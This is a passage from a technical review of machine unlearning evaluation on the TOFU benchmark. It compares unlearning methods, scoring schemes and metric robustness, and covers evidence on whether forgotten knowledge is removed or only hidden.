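With the code in one place, Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on Llama-3.2-1B and allowed each 27 tuning trials. Besides NPO, SimNPO, gradient difference and two kinds of "I don't know" training, they included three methods from elsewhere:

- RMU, developed for WMDP, pushes the model's internal activations on forget-set text towards a random direction and keeps those on retain-set text unchanged.
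- UNDIAL lowers the score of the right token in the model's own predictions, then trains the model to match the result.
- AltPO trains the model to prefer plausible false answers, which the model itself has written.

The composite score has three parts. The forgetting part combines four measures of how much the model still knows about the forgotten authors, inverted so that higher means less knowledge. The privacy part uses four membership inference attacks and is high when they give similar results on the unlearned model and the retain model. The utility part combines model utility with a check for gibberish in answers about the forgotten authors. The composite is the harmonic mean of the three parts, so one very low part makes the whole score low.

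| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Composite | Composite without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| "I don't know", fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
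| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| "I don't know", DPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO comes first with 0.53, just ahead of RMU and not far below the retain model. Take privacy out and gradient difference jumps from last place to first, while SimNPO drops to sixth. (For the retain model, the paper prints 0.58 in both rankings, but its forgetting and utility scores give 0.47 for the second.)

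The second ranking is hard to defend because it places the retain model, the intended ideal, below six of the eight methods. The retain model never learned about the forgotten authors but still guesses some words of the answers correctly, so its forgetting score is only 0.31. Gradient difference reaches 0.97 by over-unlearning, which the composite score does not penalise without its privacy part.

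The first ranking has a problem too, because it penalised methods for forgetting too much after the tuning had favoured settings that forget as much as possible. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by combining only the forgetting and utility scores, since a real developer would have neither a retain model nor matched held-out data for the privacy tests. NPO's score of 0.15 is low almost entirely because its privacy score is 0.06, and gentler settings might have given a very different result. Dorna and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model during tuning can change the rankings significantly, and they leave open which ranking procedure is best.

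### The same method with default settings

Forget quality is not part of the composite, so a method can lead this ranking and still fail TOFU's own test. The repository also has a page of untuned results, which locuslab provides only so that users can check that they can reproduce them. On that page, NPO does better than SimNPO, the reverse of their order in the ranking. On forget10, untuned NPO has a forget quality of 0.42 on one model and 0.02 on another. Untuned SimNPO scores about 10⁻¹⁹⁸ and 10⁻²⁰³, close to the value for two sets of truth ratios that do not overlap. SimNPO's model utility, at 0.60 and 0.54, does not reflect this failure.

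The value of β may explain the failure. The page lists a β of 0.1 "where applicable", whereas Dorna and colleagues tried 3.5 and 4.5 when they tuned SimNPO. NPO applies β to the probability of the whole answer, but SimNPO applies it to the length-adjusted probability, which changes far less, so the same β has a much weaker effect. SimNPO's weight falls to half its maximum when the length-adjusted probability drops to 0.76 if β is 4, but only when it drops to about 0.00002 if β is 0.1. If the untuned runs did use 0.1, SimNPO's weight barely fell during unlearning, and the method behaved much like gradient ascent.

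RMU is also sensitive to the setup. Its untuned version passes on forget01 with both models, with scores of 0.40 and 0.16, but fails with both on the larger forget10 task, where one model keeps a utility of 0.59 and the other falls to 0.03. The maintainers warn that careful tuning can improve SimNPO and RMU significantly, and ask researchers to tune their methods before adding results to a separate leaderboard.

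## Does a high TOFU score mean that the information is gone?

A high TOFU score does not prove that a model has lost the information. A filter that looks for the forgotten authors' names can block almost every question in the forget set, and many models still hold traces of answers they no longer give. But some of this evidence is weaker than it looks, and TOFU's critics relied on its own retain models for much of it.

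### One author per question

Each TOFU question is about one author, who belongs to either the forget set or the retain set. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that a method can exploit this by learning to tell the two kinds of question apart. To test this, they paired questions so that each prompt covered one forgotten author and one retained author. In one prompt, they asked which author was born in Astana on 7 February 1952 (Nikolai Abilov, forgotten) and which was born in Accra on 17 July 1953 (Adwoa Ampomah, retained). The retain model named Ampomah correctly but wrote something vague about historical fiction instead of naming Abilov.

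Unlearned models handled the pairs badly. A model trained with preference optimisation, which teaches it to say it doesn't know, replied only that it wasn't sure it could help. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect questions about forgotten data and then corrupts them, let the same prompt through, and the model named both authors. Over the whole set of pairs, models using either method more often refused the entire prompt, so they scored far lower on the retained question than when it stood alone. Gradient ascent scored lower than both on the retained question alone, but about the same when it was paired, perhaps because the method doesn't teach a refusal that a forgotten name could trigger.

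The name filter is even cruder. Thaker and colleagues left the model unchanged, searched each question and answer for the full name of a forgotten author and, if they found one, replaced the answer with a fixed apology. The filter abstained on every forget question in forget01 and forget05 and on 99.7% of those in forget10, where one question and answer gave only a surname. It removed no correct answers on the retain set.

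Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, built a subtler filter. Their system drafts each answer with the original model, rejects the draft if an unlearned model finds it much less likely, and tries again without the rejected words. They report that its forgetting score approaches that of a retrained model, although every answer still comes from a model that learned the data. (They measured forgetting by the names and other details that a model recalled, not by forget quality.)

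The TOFU paper gives good grounds for rejecting the name filter. It rules out methods that leave the information in the weights, and it requires a model that behaves like the retain model, which makes up an answer instead of apologising. Thaker and colleagues concede in a footnote that a fixed refusal fails this second requirement. Their filter can't receive a forget quality score, because it gives every answer containing a forgotten name a probability of zero, which leaves the truth ratio undefined. But they also point out that nobody has settled whether an invented answer is better than a refusal. A real person who asked to be forgotten might well prefer a refusal to a false biography.

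The paired questions are harder to dismiss because they are ordinary questions that the retain model answers well. They are also easy to add to the benchmark, and Thaker and colleagues have released them. Despite their criticism, Thaker and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on fine-tuning tasks like TOFU, where retraining is possible and gives an accurate standard of comparison.

### Testing the metrics

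Dorna and colleagues, three of whom also created TOFU, tested 12 metrics on models whose training they controlled. A faithful metric should give higher scores to models that have the knowledge than to models that lack it. They trained 30 models on information about the forget10 authors, in forms such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 on similar text without that information. They measured faithfulness as the chance that a randomly chosen model from the first group scores higher than one from the second, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

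They also wanted a metric to be robust, meaning that its verdict should hold up when someone alters the model. For this they used about 400 unlearned models, leaving out any that had lost more than 20% of their utility or that the metric did not judge to have forgotten. Storing the weights at lower precision, known as quantisation, adds no information, so the measured knowledge should not rise. Training on the forget set does add information, so there the retain model provides the standard:

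relearning robustness = retain model's gain ÷ unlearned model's gain, up to a maximum of 1

If the information is gone, the unlearned model should learn it no faster than a model that never had it. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness to quantisation | Robustness to relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
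| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

Extraction strength performed best of the 12 metrics. It measures how little of an answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest word for word, so a model that needs the first three tokens of ten scores 0.7. The truth ratio was the most faithful metric but one of the least robust to relearning. A robustness of 0.43 means that the unlearned model gains about 2.3 times as much as the retain model from the same training. A model's truth ratio can therefore suggest that the information is gone even when the model would relearn it much faster than the retain model would learn it.

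These results apply only indirectly to forget quality, which was not among the 12 metrics. Dorna and colleagues tested their own version of the truth ratio as a single score per model, whereas forget quality compares the full distribution of truth ratios with the retain model's. The relearning figures also depend on the unlearning methods in the pool. If those methods had removed more of the information, every metric would have looked more robust.

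Model utility is also an imperfect measure, because its questions about retained authors come from the retain set, which methods may train on. Shkabrii and colleagues found that NPO and UNDIAL could raise utility above that of the original model, and they attribute this to the overlap. On forget10, 10 of 11 methods failed a separate test of retained knowledge by Tiwary and colleagues.

### Comparing everything a model might answer

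Forget quality looks only at the answers that GPT-4 wrote for each question. Cho and colleagues proposed in October 2025 to compare all the answers that two models might give, using a metric called FADE (Functional Alignment for Distributional Equivalence). They draw 100 answers to each question from the retain model and 100 from the unlearned model, then calculate how probable each answer is under both:

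FADE = average of log(p_retain ÷ p_unlearned) over the retain model's answers + average of log(p_unlearned ÷ p_retain) over the unlearned model's answers

The result is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it has no upper limit. Cho and colleagues use the small difference between retain models trained with different seeds as the realistic target.

One of their examples is a question about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father. A retain model, which has to guess, most often answers that he is a professional videographer, with a probability of about 0.3. Two other retain models give that answer probabilities of about 0.06 and 0.002. The probability is about 10⁻¹¹ after NPO and about 10⁻⁸⁰⁶ after gradient ascent. The gradient ascent model just repeats the word "narratives".

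Cho and colleagues ran five methods on Llama-3.1-8B, and none came close to the retain model. Gradient ascent and gradient difference moved further from it as unlearning went on, while NPO and DPO levelled off well short of it. The most worrying case is inverted hinge loss, which had nearly perfect forget quality on forget10 and good model utility, yet answered the question about the father with "the the the".

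However, a bad FADE score does not mean that the information is still there. FADE measures distance from the retain model, so a model that can only write "narratives" scores badly even though it reveals nothing. The metric is better at detecting broken answers and refusals that reveal the unlearning than at finding leftover knowledge. Cho and colleagues also used the same learning rate for every method, and gentler settings might have done less damage. FADE needs a retain model, so it works only as a stricter score within benchmarks such as TOFU.

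### Hidden or removed?

A model may stop giving an answer because the information is gone or because something now blocks the model from outputting it. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, looked for blocked information in 398 unlearned TOFU models that Dorna and colleagues had released. They asked questions that pointed to a forgotten author without giving the answer. When a model did not produce the answer, they translated the activity in its middle and later layers into words and checked whether words tied to the author were among the top ten. On their scale, the retain model scores 0 and the target model scores 1.

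Of the 398 models, 85% had more internal access to the forgotten authors than the retain model did. The median score was 0.69, so a typical model had closed less than a third of the gap. Medians varied widely by method, at 1.00 for fine-tuning on "I don't know" answers, 0.88 for RMU, 0.62 for SimNPO and 0.00 for NPO. These results differ greatly from the ranking by Dorna and colleagues, in which SimNPO and RMU led and NPO was near the bottom. However, the ranking is not directly comparable with the medians, because it used one tuned model per method and the medians cover many settings, some of which barely unlearned anything.

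Internal traces matter more if they predict whether the knowledge will come back. Song and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge from some of the models, using the same method for each, and compared the results with the trace scores they had recorded beforehand. Models with higher scores recovered more of the knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.35) and needed fewer steps to do so (−0.70). The correlation with the amount recovered was only 0.18 among models with a forget quality above 0.01, so the scores predicted this least well for the models that looked most successful. For individual facts, they predicted recovery no better than chance. A developer could therefore use the scores to compare two models, but not to establish that a particular fact, such as someone's old address, is gone.

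Training a model to lower the score doesn't help either. When Song and colleagues tried this, the score fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of forgotten answers that came back rose from 28% to 39%. The training had apparently made the traces harder to detect without removing them.

The same experiments also provide the best evidence against the claim that unlearning only hides information. After gradient difference, only 2.5% of the answers came back with some settings, but 80% did with others. For RMU, the figures were 0% and 70%. The gradient-difference model with 2.5% recovery still had a utility of 0.56, so it had not simply stopped working. Song and colleagues give no utility for the RMU models. Unlearning can therefore be hard to undo on TOFU, but the choice of method alone is a poor predictor of whether it will be.

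In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) reported a less encouraging result. They scored six methods on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then used forget01 to stress-test the four that change the model's weights.

| Model | Forget quality | Responses counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
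| "Unprotected base model" | – | 87.5% |

Taken at face value, these results show that unlearning achieved almost nothing, but they depend on a low threshold for what counts as a leak. Another language model, acting as judge, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak. A person who checked ten responses agreed with seven of the classifications. Two of the three errors were plausible but false answers counted as leaks, and the third was a real leak that the judge missed. The judge's scores also correlated strongly (0.92) with word overlap with the reference answer, and TOFU answers inflate that overlap by repeating the question.

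The example highlighted by Gupta and colleagues has a similar problem. The SimNPO model, with its forget quality of 0.999, correctly stated that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City. A model not trained on any facts about him could have guessed that from his surname. A comparison with the retain model would show how many of the apparent leaks come from guessing and shared wording. Without it, the range of 73% to 84% is better read as a warning than as an estimate of how much knowledge survived.

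Plain questions in seven other languages produced far fewer leaks, in 2.95% of responses. Gupta and colleagues found none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but they counted leaks by word overlap, which may miss correct answers in another script.

### Facts from fine-tuning and facts from pretraining

All these experiments remove facts that the model learned in a few passes through short questions and answers. Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, show that the form of the training text affects how easily a fact can be removed. They fine-tuned models on the same facts written in different ways, using an expanded version of TOFU and a second dataset of 862 facts about 100 invented people. They tried to remove some of the facts with gradient ascent and with task vectors, a method that subtracts the change in weights produced by training on those facts.

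Their main score measures how much of the knowledge a model should keep survives as the knowledge it should forget disappears. A score of 0.5 means both disappear at the same rate, and higher is better. Training on several paraphrases of each fact, instead of one wording, made unlearning at least as effective in 44 of 48 comparisons, though many gains were small.

Mixing facts to forget with facts to keep had the opposite effect. When passages in the second dataset combined them, most scores were close to 0.5, so the methods could hardly separate the two. Scores were 0.58 to 0.60 on TOFU passages, which each covered a single author about whom everything was to be removed. When Wu and colleagues changed the second dataset so that the task there also removed whole people, the scores rose in all 18 comparisons. Deleting whole authors, as TOFU does, seems to make the task easier.

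Shkabrii and colleagues found a similar difficulty in their own test with occupations and university majors. RMU removed the occupations, but accuracy on the majors fell from 99% to 19%. Their method, PINT, kept it at 97%. PINT weakens the statistical link between the model's internal representation of the text so far and the next word.

If these findings carry over to pretraining, the many wordings of a famous person's details on the web should help unlearning, but those details also share paragraphs with facts that the model ought to keep, which should make it harder. A private individual with one Wikipedia article, the case that originally motivated TOFU, would face the same difficulty without the help of varied wording. This is a guess, since Wu and colleagues tested only fine-tuned models.

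In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues tested PINT on knowledge from pretraining as well as on TOFU. It lowered Llama-3-70B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 53.0% to 27.6%, where guessing would give 25%, while the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by only 0.2 points. So a method that works on TOFU can also suppress knowledge that a much larger model learned in pretraining. But WMDP has no retrained model to compare with, and we can't tell from an accuracy close to guessing whether the knowledge is gone or merely blocked.

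They also used a 2.7-billion-parameter model whose developers had added random noise to some of the pretraining inputs. A statistical test can detect whether a model was trained on a particular piece of noise. A model that never encountered the noise should show no trace of it, so the test needs no retrained model for comparison. PINT made the noise undetectable while keeping 91% of the model's utility, while the best of six other methods kept 63%. This gap was wider than in any of the other settings, including TOFU, so methods that perform similarly on TOFU may not perform similarly on pretraining data.

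However, the 48 planted sequences were random noise, and unlearning them may have little in common with unlearning someone's birthplace. They also came from the last tenth of pretraining, where the traces are strongest. Because the settings differ in model, data and measure of success, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of pretraining.

TOFU's designers accepted this gap to get a controlled test, and most of the flaws described here would have been much harder to find without one. Testing pretrained facts equally well would require pretraining two models from scratch, one with the facts and one without. Wu and colleagues left that experiment to future work because of its cost.
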